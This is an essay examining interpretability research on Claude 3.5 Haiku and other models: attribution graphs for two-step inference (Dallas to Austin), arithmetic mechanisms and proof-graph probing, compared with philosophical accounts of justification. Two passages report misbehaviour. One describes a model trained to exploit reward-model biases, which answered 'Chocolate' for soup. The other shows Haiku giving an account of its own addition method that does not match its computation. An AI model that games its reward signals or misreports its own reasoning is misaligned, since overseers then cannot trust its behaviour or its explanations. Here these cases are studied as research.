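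Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". Its small errors compound from layer to layer, so the researchers adjust it for each prompt they study. At every layer and token, they measure the gap between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's, and add it back as an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, fixing how much each token draws on each earlier token at the amounts recorded from the real model, and do the same with a rescaling step called normalization. The adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the real one on that prompt, but it may get there by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

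With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The weight of the edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the target on this prompt. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its total input, and the feature switches on if that total passes a threshold. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the candidate next tokens and the errors. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace an influence back beyond them.

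Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, the researchers calculate how much each node influences the output by every route. They take the absolute value of each edge weight and rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. If A now stands for the matrix of rescaled weights, A gives the influence along single links, A² along routes of two links, and so on. The total is

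B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. This is the matrix version of the familiar sum x + x² + x³ + … = 1/(1 − x) − 1. The researchers keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80 percent of the influence on the output and then discard weak edges. That typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

In the last stage, a person reads examples of text that activate each remaining feature, labels the feature, and groups features that play the same role on this prompt into a "supernode". Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

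### A toy graph

The following graph is illustrative, with invented numbers and far fewer nodes than any real one. It also leaves out the word "capital".

| Target | Input from Dallas | Input from Texas | Input from error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.8 | – | 0.2 |
| Austin | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Influence along a route is the product of its links:

- Dallas → Texas → Austin carries 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
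- The shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin carries 0.30.
- Error carries 0.1 directly and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 through Texas, so 0.22 is unexplained.

The entry in B for Dallas and Austin is 0.78, which adds the shortcut and the inference together. To separate them, we have to go back to A, which has 0.30 for the shortcut, and A², which has 0.48 for the inference.

These numbers are shares of influence, not of confidence. Cutting the shortcut would not lower the probability of "Austin" by 30 percentage points, because the effect would depend on how far the remaining input was above the relevant thresholds and on what the competing words received. Because B uses absolute values, it also counts a feature that suppresses "Austin" in the same way as one that promotes it. Haiku has a suppressing feature that is active where "Austin" is the likely next word and makes the model less likely to output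 it. A justification graph would have to mark that feature as a consideration against the answer, if it is a consideration at all.

A weak route can also have a large effect on the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of the model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, including a supposed tendency to score recipes higher if they contain chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The route through the features for these biases was quite weak, and routes from ordinary cooking features were stronger, but pushing the bias features in the opposite direction changed the answer to "vegetables".

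### Texas inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the Dallas graph, the researchers grouped several features under the label "Texas". Each represented a different Texas-related context, such as the state's law and government, and none was specific to Dallas or Austin. Other features responded to the word "capital" or to the idea of a capital in various languages, including Chinese and Turkish. Late in the network, features labelled "say a capital" promoted the names of capitals in general, and others promoted "Austin" specifically. One of the "Austin" features was most active on text about landmarks in central Texas, but its relevant effect here was to make "Austin" more likely.

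The "Dallas" features, and to a lesser extent the "state" features, activated "Texas". Separately, "capital" activated "say a capital". Together, the "Texas" and "say a capital" groups raised the probability of "Austin", both directly and by activating "say Austin". The shortcut was a separate edge from "Dallas" straight to "say Austin".

This is close to the obvious justification, but its nodes are concepts rather than claims. No node stands for "Dallas is in Texas" or "the capital of Texas is Austin". If the model believes those things, the beliefs are presumably in the weights that make "Dallas" activate "Texas" and make "Texas" and "say a capital" promote "Austin". So part of what a philosopher would write as a premise appears in the attribution graph as an arrow. To turn an attribution graph into a justification graph, someone has to add the missing claims.

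The arrows also combine differently. In Berker's terms, the claims about Texas and its capital give y-support, because neither establishes the answer without the other. An attribution graph has a separate arrow from each group, and their effects add up. A feature can still require both inputs if neither alone is enough to pass its threshold, but a simplified diagram of the graph doesn't show whether it does.

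### Inhibiting one step and replacing another

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They settled the labels and groups before measuring any effects, then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to −2 times their original activation.

Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged. The model's most likely answers were then two other state capitals, Albany (34 percent) and Sacramento (33 percent). Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with words that were not capitals. Inhibition can therefore disrupt the model's representation of the state while largely preserving its representation of the need for a capital, and vice versa.

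In four of the five inhibition runs they published, the probability of "Austin" fell to 6 percent or less, and in the fifth it stayed at 91 percent. In two of the four, the most likely next word was "Texas". These results resemble the step-wise pattern from the letter example, where a cut in one of a few places makes the belief collapse. But setting a feature to −2 times its value does more than remove it, because it pushes the model away from whatever the feature represents. Ameisen and colleagues say they often have to overcompensate like this to change an answer, and they suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. So the collapse doesn't show that "Austin" would disappear if "Texas" were merely absent.

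The replacement experiment is more convincing because it tests for a particular wrong answer. The researchers gave Haiku the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph that ran through "California" to "Sacramento". They then went back to the Dallas sentence, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97 percent, although the sentence still contained "Dallas". They repeated this with features from four other prompts.

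| Features put in place of "Texas" | City in the prompt they came from | Strength | Answer to the Dallas prompt | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

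Replacing the "Texas" features with those of another place produced that place's capital, which indicates that the features influence the answer. A memorized link between Dallas and Austin also would not easily explain the answer "Constantinople". Later parts of the network seem to look up the capital of whatever place the middle step supplies. The replacement features had to be made stronger for places that aren't US states, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such places fit less naturally into a mechanism that the prompt had set up for states.

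The paper concludes that the shortcut is still present, and that two-step reasoning "coexists alongside 'shortcut' reasoning". The swap shows that the shortcut could not keep the answer at "Austin" when California was strongly activated. The shortcut might still have been enough if "Texas" had failed to activate. Testing this would require removing the Texas step without pushing against it and without touching "Dallas", then measuring how much of the 98 percent remained.

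The shortcut also matters for the basing relation, because Haiku's answer seems to rest on both the shortcut and the route through Texas. That route is a good reason for the answer, and the swap shows that the model used it. A bare association between Dallas and Austin is a much poorer reason, because it would favor Austin even if the question were about the state's largest city. No experiment here measures how much each contributes.

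### One step made of many features

"Texas" is a single node only because people grouped its features. Ameisen and colleagues often find many features in a graph that seem to do similar things, and conclude that each is best understood as contributing part of some component of the mechanism. In one test, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them. Features also became more specialized as the transcoder grew.

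The model may reach its answer about Dallas by steps at one scale and holistically at another. Going from "Texas" to "Austin" is a single step between two ideas, but many features contribute to it, and perhaps no single one is necessary. The letter's hundred habits could have a similar structure if most of them first supported an intermediate claim such as "the writer is informal". I would not call either description the true one, since they describe parts of different sizes.

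The length of a chain also depends on the replacement model. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, a layer-by-layer transcoder produced a path of seven links made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. On a capital-analogy prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 links with the layer-by-layer transcoder and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. Most of the extra links passed the same idea along. But Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in the longer graph, which the shorter graph does not show. If the real model works that way, the neat step from city to country is partly an artifact of the method, and the number of arrows in a graph is a poor measure of how many inferences a model made.

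Lindsey and colleagues write that they found parallel routes like those in the Dallas example in almost every prompt they investigated, including addition. When a small 18-layer research model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route leads from the word "sport" to sports in general, and another leads from the name to promoting basketball and suppressing football. Inhibiting either route has a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other route. Each route rules out some wrong answers, so they seem to work together more like premises than like rival guesses.

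### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and describe them as existence proofs. The Dallas example therefore shows that a two-step inference can happen inside a forward pass, but not how often this happens.

Several measurements suggest why the other prompts are harder. For Haiku, the largest transcoder had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, averaged across layers. For the 18-layer model, the figure was about 11.5 percent. With its MLPs replaced and no error nodes to correct it, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. (The researchers had restricted these to cases where the original was right but less than 80 percent confident, so as to leave out trivial predictions.)

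Two scores measure how much of an individual graph comes from interpretable nodes rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. In the toy graph it would be 0.78. The completeness score gives partial credit for nodes that have most of their inputs explained, so it is usually higher. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a sentence about patent examiners that ends in "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The layer-by-layer version scored 0.78 and 0.37. These values come from a single prompt, apparently on the 18-layer model, so they are not an average for Haiku.

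Pruning costs some of this coverage. The researchers drew the graph for one acronym prompt at four levels of detail:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 236 raises the score by only half. Influence on this prompt is very unevenly spread, so a short diagram does much better here than a list of ten habits did for the letter. But there are also many small contributions, and a six-box diagram leaves most of them out. Ameisen and colleagues did not score their hand-drawn diagrams for sufficiency because these omit "boring" but necessary parts, such as the features that detect that a prompt is about arithmetic.

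On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another according to the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers disturbed the real model and the replacement in the same way, the resulting changes were similar in direction one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The researchers add that some confirmations are nearly automatic, because with attention frozen, inhibiting a feature almost has to affect the features it feeds directly. Later effects and, above all, the model's answer are more informative, so the answer "Sacramento" is stronger evidence than the weakening of "Texas".

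Frozen attention causes the most serious gap. The graph records what information attention moved but not why. When Haiku is asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph traces this to features on the tokens after option B that mark it as correct, but it doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, which is the only part worth having in a justification graph. Error nodes can obstruct tracing just as much. When the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had prompted the refusal.

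The graphs also normally include only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names switch off. If the model answers a question because these features are off, their inactivity is part of the explanation, much as Doyle's outlist makes a conclusion depend on what the program does not accept. An attribution graph leaves that condition out unless someone already suspects it and adds the inactive features by hand.

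### The same question in other models

Researchers have since found the two-step route in Gemma-2-2B, a relatively weak model from Google. A 2025 review of circuit research, by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at several organizations, describes the graph. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, and it too had shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. The review calls such graphs "execution traces" because each one records a single run. A graph can show how the model got from Dallas to Austin without showing how it stores facts about capitals in general.

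Earlier work by Arora, Wu and colleagues, cited in their paper *ADAG* (2026), found very similar circuitry in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the model first recalls the state and then its capital. That work used the model's ordinary MLP neurons and no transcoder, so the Texas step is unlikely to be an artifact of Anthropic's transcoder, although both methods simplify attention in similar ways.

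ADAG's new contribution is to automate the labeling. For each neuron, it computes which words of the prompt the neuron's activation depends on and which candidate next words the neuron promotes or suppresses. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, so neurons with opposite effects on the answer seldom share a group. One language model then writes a description of each group. Another receives the description and the same texts, and predicts the group's scores without seeing them. The correlation between predicted and actual scores measures how good the description is.

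On eight groups from the capitals task, human and automatic descriptions of what the groups respond to did about equally well on average, with correlations of 0.779 and 0.774. For effects on the output, the automatic descriptions did better, at 0.812 against 0.648. The automatic descriptions did worse on some groups, such as "say Austin", where the description of what the group responds to scored 0.437 against 0.665 for the human one. A person still had to choose the number of groups, which determines whether Texas is one node or several.

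Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method on many more graphs. They gave a language model a description of each feature and asked it to group the features. This cost about five cents for a small graph, whereas full annotation can take a researcher one or two hours. The method found a group for the middle step in 97 of 100 two-step questions given to Gemma-2-2B. The middle step was a US state in half the questions and a country in the other half. They checked the remaining three by hand and found that the method had missed the relevant features in two, while the pruned graph for the third contained no such features.

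The annotating model also saw the question and Gemma's most likely answers. Any reader of "the capital of the state containing Dallas" would expect to find Texas, so the 97 could partly reflect the annotator's expectations. Patel and colleagues addressed this by intervening on the middle group. Setting it to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling it raised that probability, both on questions Gemma had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong. Setting the group to zero simply removes it, so the objection to the −2 setting in the Haiku experiment doesn't apply. These results are also the best evidence so far that the middle step is common on questions of this form, at least in one small model.

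They then annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had another language model rate how interesting each graph was, using criteria they had written themselves. They reviewed the top ten and present two. In the first, Gemma completes a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers are active although the sentence doesn't mention water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The river looks like an unstated intermediate idea. In the second, the model has to name the Academy Award a film won, and groups for animation, documentary and other categories are active at the same time as competing answers. Two graphs picked for their interest don't show how common either pattern is in ordinary text. On arithmetic, the method's labels were too coarse to capture structure that other researchers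 had already found.

A model could take the same middle step on different questions but use a different mechanism each time. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares graphs for Dallas and Oakland, among other pairs, and reports that features in early layers transferred at a rate of 64 percent when one name replaced another. Features that promote a specific answer were in later layers and were more specialized. Davies's condition of causal systematicity requires a common mechanism for questions with a common pattern. The early-layer result roughly fits that condition, though the sharing is partial and the sample of prompts is small.

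### Unspoken steps with more than one use

The Dallas experiments tested only one use of "Texas", finding a capital. A person who silently works out that Dallas is in Texas can usually also say so, keep it in mind and use it to answer another question. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) starts from the difference between the small part of brain activity that we can describe and reason with and the much larger part that we can't. The paper it introduces, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, claims in its title that the internal states a model can put into words play a role comparable to that of the small part.

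If that is right, the "Texas" in Haiku's forward pass could be either a link in a fixed routine for capitals or a conclusion that the rest of the network can also use. The result of the swap experiment is consistent with both. A suitable test would replace "Texas" with "California" and then ask about something else, such as the state's governor or which state the model had in mind. If all the answers changed together, "Texas" would be much more like a belief, and it would be justified to draw several arrows from it in a justification graph.

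Lindsey and colleagues did find one internal representation with more than one effect, when Haiku was writing verse. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. Without intervention, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had shaped the words before it as well as the rhyme. They found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

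## Adding 36 and 59: a right answer without the textbook derivation

Almost anyone justifying "Austin" in writing would mention Texas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did use a "Texas" step. Addition is a harder comparison because schools teach a standard derivation. To add 36 and 59, a pupil adds the ones to get 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1, then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9 tens, for an answer of 95. This justification is step-wise because the tens digit depends on the carry, which depends on the sum of the ones.

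Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=". Haiku correctly answered 95. One route through the network estimated the size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the two joined near the end. As the researchers describe them, neither route includes the carry used in the textbook method.

### Two routes to 95

Labels for features are usually rough, but here the researchers could check them thoroughly. They recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted it with one number on each axis. A feature that depends on the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that depends on the last digits appears as a regular grid.

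Lindsey and colleagues name the main features on each route:

| Stage | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Number to add | "add something near 57" | "add something ending in 9" |
| Combination | "something near 36 plus something near 60" | "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9" |
| Result | "the sum is near 92" | "the sum ends in 5" |

The results then activated features for sums ending in 95, which promoted the answer. Another path estimated the size of the sum with moderate precision.

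An estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 are enough to determine the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and the closest to 92 is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. As long as the estimate is off by less than 5, the nearest number with the right last digit is the right sum. The model needs no separate carry because the estimate already reflects both numbers in full, including their ones digits.

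The features in the middle row are a kind of lookup table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs them. Suppose one feature added a contribution from each number and responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four contributions also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature's combined input is the same for both pairs of sums. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both pass the feature's threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must pass it too, and the feature would respond to a sum of 4 or 6 as if it were 5. The network therefore has to recognize particular combinations before it can represent their sum. For last digits, this amounts to having memorized the one-digit addition table, as many people have.

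### Suppressing one route at a time

To test the graph, the researchers set one group of features at a time to the negative of its original activation. Inhibiting the last-digit features of either number suppressed the whole last-digit route and the "sum ends in 95" features, but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. Inhibiting the rough-size features of either number suppressed the size route but did not affect the last-digit route.

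The answers changed too. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 + 6 would have given 92. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. Suppressing the lookup features for 6 and 9 spread the answer over a range of about 5. Suppressing the final "ends in 95" features spread it over a wider range, perhaps because the estimate near 92 was still active.

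Haiku uses the same lookup feature in text that contains no explicit sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku had to predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the lookup feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence for the kind of common mechanism that Davies required for tacit knowledge.

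The changed answers are weaker evidence against carrying, because 9 + 9 also produces a carry and the schoolbook method would give 98 as well. Replacing "6 plus 9" with "1 plus 2" would be a better test. With no carry, the schoolbook method would give 83, whereas the two routes would give 93, the number ending in 3 that is nearest the estimate. The stronger evidence is that the estimate remained intact when the last-digit route did not, since a tens digit that depended on a carry should have been disrupted too.

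### Ten thousand sums

A graph for one sum might show something peculiar to that sum, so Ameisen and colleagues examined the fixed weights connecting all the features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. In their smaller 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on these problems. Most of the connections made sense. Features for a particular number fed lookup features, which fed features for the sum.

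Almost none of the features represented the full answer until the last layers. The researchers conclude that the models use "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program". This part of the study covers many more sums than the interventions do, but it shows only which features can influence each other and doesn't test the effects of disturbing them. It also covers only direct connections, leaving out those that run through attention.

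### A bag of heuristics

The word "heuristics" came from earlier work. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (October 2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied all four arithmetic operations in four models: Llama 3 in two sizes, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published snapshots of its training. They examined the models' own neurons, without a transcoder.

To find the parts of Llama 3 8B that mattered, the researchers swapped in activations from other arithmetic problems, one component at a time. They then replaced the activations everywhere else with their averages, and the correct answer kept 96 percent of its score on average. This score measures how strongly the model favors the right answer on problems it already gets right, not how many problems it solves, although the researchers describe the result as 96 percent of the model's performance. About 200 neurons in each middle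 and late layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for a high score.

Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. In the researchers' example, 226 − 68, one neuron responds when the result is between 150 and 180. Others respond to even numbers, remainders, particular digits or two equal numbers. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. It counted a match when the problems that most activated the neuron overlapped by at least 60 percent with those predicted by the pattern. The researchers wrote the list of patterns by hand and included a large number of ranges and remainders, so some matches may be loose.

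The removal experiments are stronger evidence. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and had a smaller effect on other problems. When the researchers chose neurons for each problem separately, disabling 25 in each layer reduced Pythia's accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered accuracy much less.

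This is much like the letter with its hundred habits. Each neuron adds a little to the score of the right answer, and such scores behave much like log-odds when the network turns them into probabilities. The errors also fit this picture. On average, more heuristics matched the problems Llama got wrong than the ones it got right, but their total contribution to the correct answer was slightly smaller. Someone who had only a list of the heuristics, without their weights, would have expected Llama to do better on the problems it got wrong.

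### Numbers on dials

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, February 2025) described the same ability as an algorithm. It studied three models on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 percent.

They found that the hidden states for a number *a* fit a pattern built from *a* itself and from

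cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair gives a position on a circle, like a hand on a dial that returns to the top every T numbers. Together with the straight line for *a*, the circles form what the authors call a generalized helix. To add two numbers, one adds their angles on each dial. For 36 and 59 this gives:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
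| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | last two digits are 95 |

The dial with period 100 would be enough if the model could read it exactly. But neighboring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that dial, compared with 36° on the dial with period 10, so a small error matters much more. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use several dials to improve accuracy.

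In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. To check that the model uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted a fitted helix for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21. Inserting the real hidden state raised it by 8.34, and inserting an equally compact summary chosen only for statistical fit raised it by 6.13.

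They suspect that the model adds the angles using identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but they could not isolate that step. The evidence is therefore strong for how the model takes in the numbers and produces the answer, but weaker for the inference between them. They also allow that the dials could be one of several methods the model uses.

### How far the accounts agree

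The three studies agree that attention brings the numbers to the final position, MLPs in the middle and late layers combine them, and information about size and remainders reinforces the same answer. *All for One* (2025) reached a similar result about where the computation happens by restricting where models could compute. On many mental arithmetic tasks, the models stayed accurate when the meaningful computation happened late in the network and only at the last token.

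Whether to call this an algorithm depends partly on the unit of description. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is one heuristic among thousands, but it could equally be a readout of the dial with period 10. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the dial method, but some, such as features for sums that begin with a 9, don't fit it.

Later work has found more organization than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, identified separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. In their example, inserting the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 while the model was adding 347 and 231 changed the answer from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51 percent of additions for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent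 for the hundreds. The rates for the 70B model were about half as high.

These groups resemble the columns of a schoolbook sum, except that the model handles them in parallel. The main experiments used only sums without a carry, where the columns don't affect each other anyway, but Baeumel and colleagues report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites studies of models with about 7 billion parameters that found something closer to the school method, with attention heads that route carries and layers that first sum the columns and then pass the carries along. Other models may therefore add differently from Haiku.

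Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B reaches a clear intermediate conclusion when asked which month comes six months after August. It first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It adds in base 10, although its representations of the months form a circle of twelve. It uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for all the tasks studied, with separate clusters for different periods. The model therefore reaches the month in two steps, but it computes the sum in the first step from several partial results in parallel.

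### The explanation Haiku gave

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum in one word and then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9. The graph for "95" in this longer conversation contained the same kinds of features on the same two routes as before.

The model's explanation is a faultless logical reconstruction because it proves that the sum is 95. An estimate and a last digit prove this only if the estimate is close enough. But the explanation is mostly wrong as a psychological reconstruction, an account of how the model reached its answer. The step 6 + 9 = 15 partly matches the lookup feature, but that feature supplies the final 5, and the described routes contain no carried 1. The model also gave the answer before the explanation, so the written steps could not have helped to produce it.

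The reply contains no errors, but checking it could not reveal how Haiku adds. Lindsey and colleagues offer a plausible reason why the model's explanation doesn't match its method. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe carrying, but it learned to add through whatever weight adjustments made its answers more accurate. Nothing in this process guarantees that the explanation will describe the mechanism.

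Even if the model's explanation had matched how it added, that would not have shown that the explanation was based on the computation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an accurate self-report from one grounded in the state it describes. A model may correctly call itself a transformer because it was trained to, without inspecting its own workings. Similarly, a model that did carry might describe carrying only because textbooks do. One could test this by changing how the model adds and checking whether its explanation changes too.

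Developers could also use training to bring a model's explanations and its computations closer together. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to give explanations that match the results of interpretability methods, and found evidence that the models drew on privileged access to their own workings. It also suggests the reverse, training a model's behavior to match its explanations, since these may be "normatively correct even if inaccurate as self-descriptions". Haiku, for example, would be trained to add by carrying the one, as it says it does.

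### Routes in place of proof lines

One can fairly object that the study has only replaced one small graph with another. The new graph also contains a short argument that the sum is 95 because it ends in 5 and lies within 4 of 92. The conclusion needs both premises, a structure Berker calls y-support. At this scale, Haiku's addition does count as step-wise, and a justification graph whose nodes are routes would describe it better than the schoolbook derivation does.

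But the argument treats a graded preference as a definite premise. Suppose, as an invented example, that the size route gives each possible answer *n* a score of −(*n* − 92)²/18, so that numbers near 92 score highest, and the last-digit route adds 6 to the score of every number ending in 5. The model then converts the total scores to probabilities over the possible sums from 0 to 198.

| Routes active | Probability of 95 | Most likely answer |
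|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.88 | 95 |
| Size only | 0.08 | 92 |
| Last digit only | 0.05 | a tie among all numbers ending in 5 |

The contributions add, as they did for the letter, but the result behaves much like an argument that needs both premises, as with the two routes to Michael Jordan's sport. A two-node graph would capture this joint support well, but like the single "Texas" node, it would omit the many small contributions inside each node.

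It would also leave out how far the method can be trusted. The schoolbook derivation works for numbers of any length because the same step repeats in every column. The argument from the two routes holds only while the estimate stays within 5 of the true sum, which for a sum near a million requires a precision of about one part in 200,000. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that the mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B is general and reliable enough to justify trust on unseen problems, provided the model keeps using it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) gives a reason for caution, based on a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on arithmetic. Probes could read the last digits of the two numbers from its hidden states but found almost no trace of the last digit of the sum. Even where the internal representation improved, accuracy collapsed on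 numbers with more digits.

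## Reading a proof graph from hidden states

In the Dallas and addition studies, researchers first traced what the model did and then compared it with a textbook justification. Other researchers start from the justification. They take problems with a known proof, draw the proof as a graph, and train probes to recover the graph from the model's hidden states. A program can score thousands of problems this way without anyone labeling features. But a probe reads the hidden states without changing them, so a match with the proof doesn't by itself show that the model used the proof's steps to reach its answer.

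### A proof with a depth for every claim

In *From Chains to DAGs*, Zhong, He and Mesgarani (2026) call their version of this test Reasoning DAG Probing. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, has links that point in one direction and never form a loop. Most of their problems come from ProofWriter, a dataset of small invented worlds that supplies facts, rules and proofs. In one world, Fiona is cold, and the question is whether she is nice. Under the rules, cold people are green, green people are young, people who are both green and young are smart, smart people are red, and people who are both green and red are nice.

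| Claim | Follows from | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona is cold | given | 0 |
| Fiona is green | cold | 1 |
| Fiona is young | green | 2 |
| Fiona is smart | green, young | 3 |
| Fiona is red | smart | 4 |
| Fiona is nice | green, red | 5 |

The researchers measure a claim's depth by counting the steps on the longest route from it to the final conclusion, then reversing the scale so that the conclusion has the highest number. "Green" supports "nice" both directly and through "young", "smart" and "red". The longer route has four steps, so the distance between them is 4. The rules appear only as links, not as nodes, much as "Dallas is in Texas" did in the attribution graph.

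For each claim, the model reads all the facts and rules followed by that claim. The researchers then average the hidden states over the claim's tokens at one layer, which gives a single list of numbers **z**. The depth probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score *s*. It learns from pairs of claims one level apart in the same proof, by reducing

loss = ln(1 + e^−(*s*(deeper) − *s*(shallower))).

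The loss is small when the deeper claim has a clearly higher score. A second probe estimates the distance between two claims from the absolute differences between their lists. In the first version of the study, the researchers linked two claims when the predicted distance and the predicted gap in depth were both below chosen limits. The extended version uses a separate probe for links.

These three properties overlap considerably. In Fiona's proof, the distance between any two claims is the difference in their depths. Someone who knew only the depths could link every pair of claims on neighboring levels and draw five of the seven correct links with no false ones. The F1 score, which combines the share of drawn links that are correct with the share of correct links that are drawn, would be 0.83. Part of this overlap comes from the definition of depth. Depth is measured along the longest route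 to the conclusion, so every claim except the conclusion has a link to some claim exactly one level deeper. Recovering the links therefore adds less to a good depth score than one might expect.

### Where in the network the proof appears

Zhong and colleagues tested six sizes of the open Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, along with differently trained versions of the 4-billion model and four models from other families. In all of them, scores followed broadly the same pattern, rising quickly in the early layers, peaking in a wide middle band and becoming less stable near the end. Larger models had higher peaks, especially for distance. Extra training in following instructions or in reasoning made little difference among models of the same size.

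In Qwen3-14B, the probe was most accurate for shallow claims in earlier layers and for deep claims in later ones, as one would expect if the network worked out the proof a few steps at a time. In one worked example, layer 22 gave the best reconstruction, recovering four of the proof's six links and adding few false ones. Layer 7 also recovered up to four, but only because the probe gave most claims similar depths and the procedure then linked them liberally.

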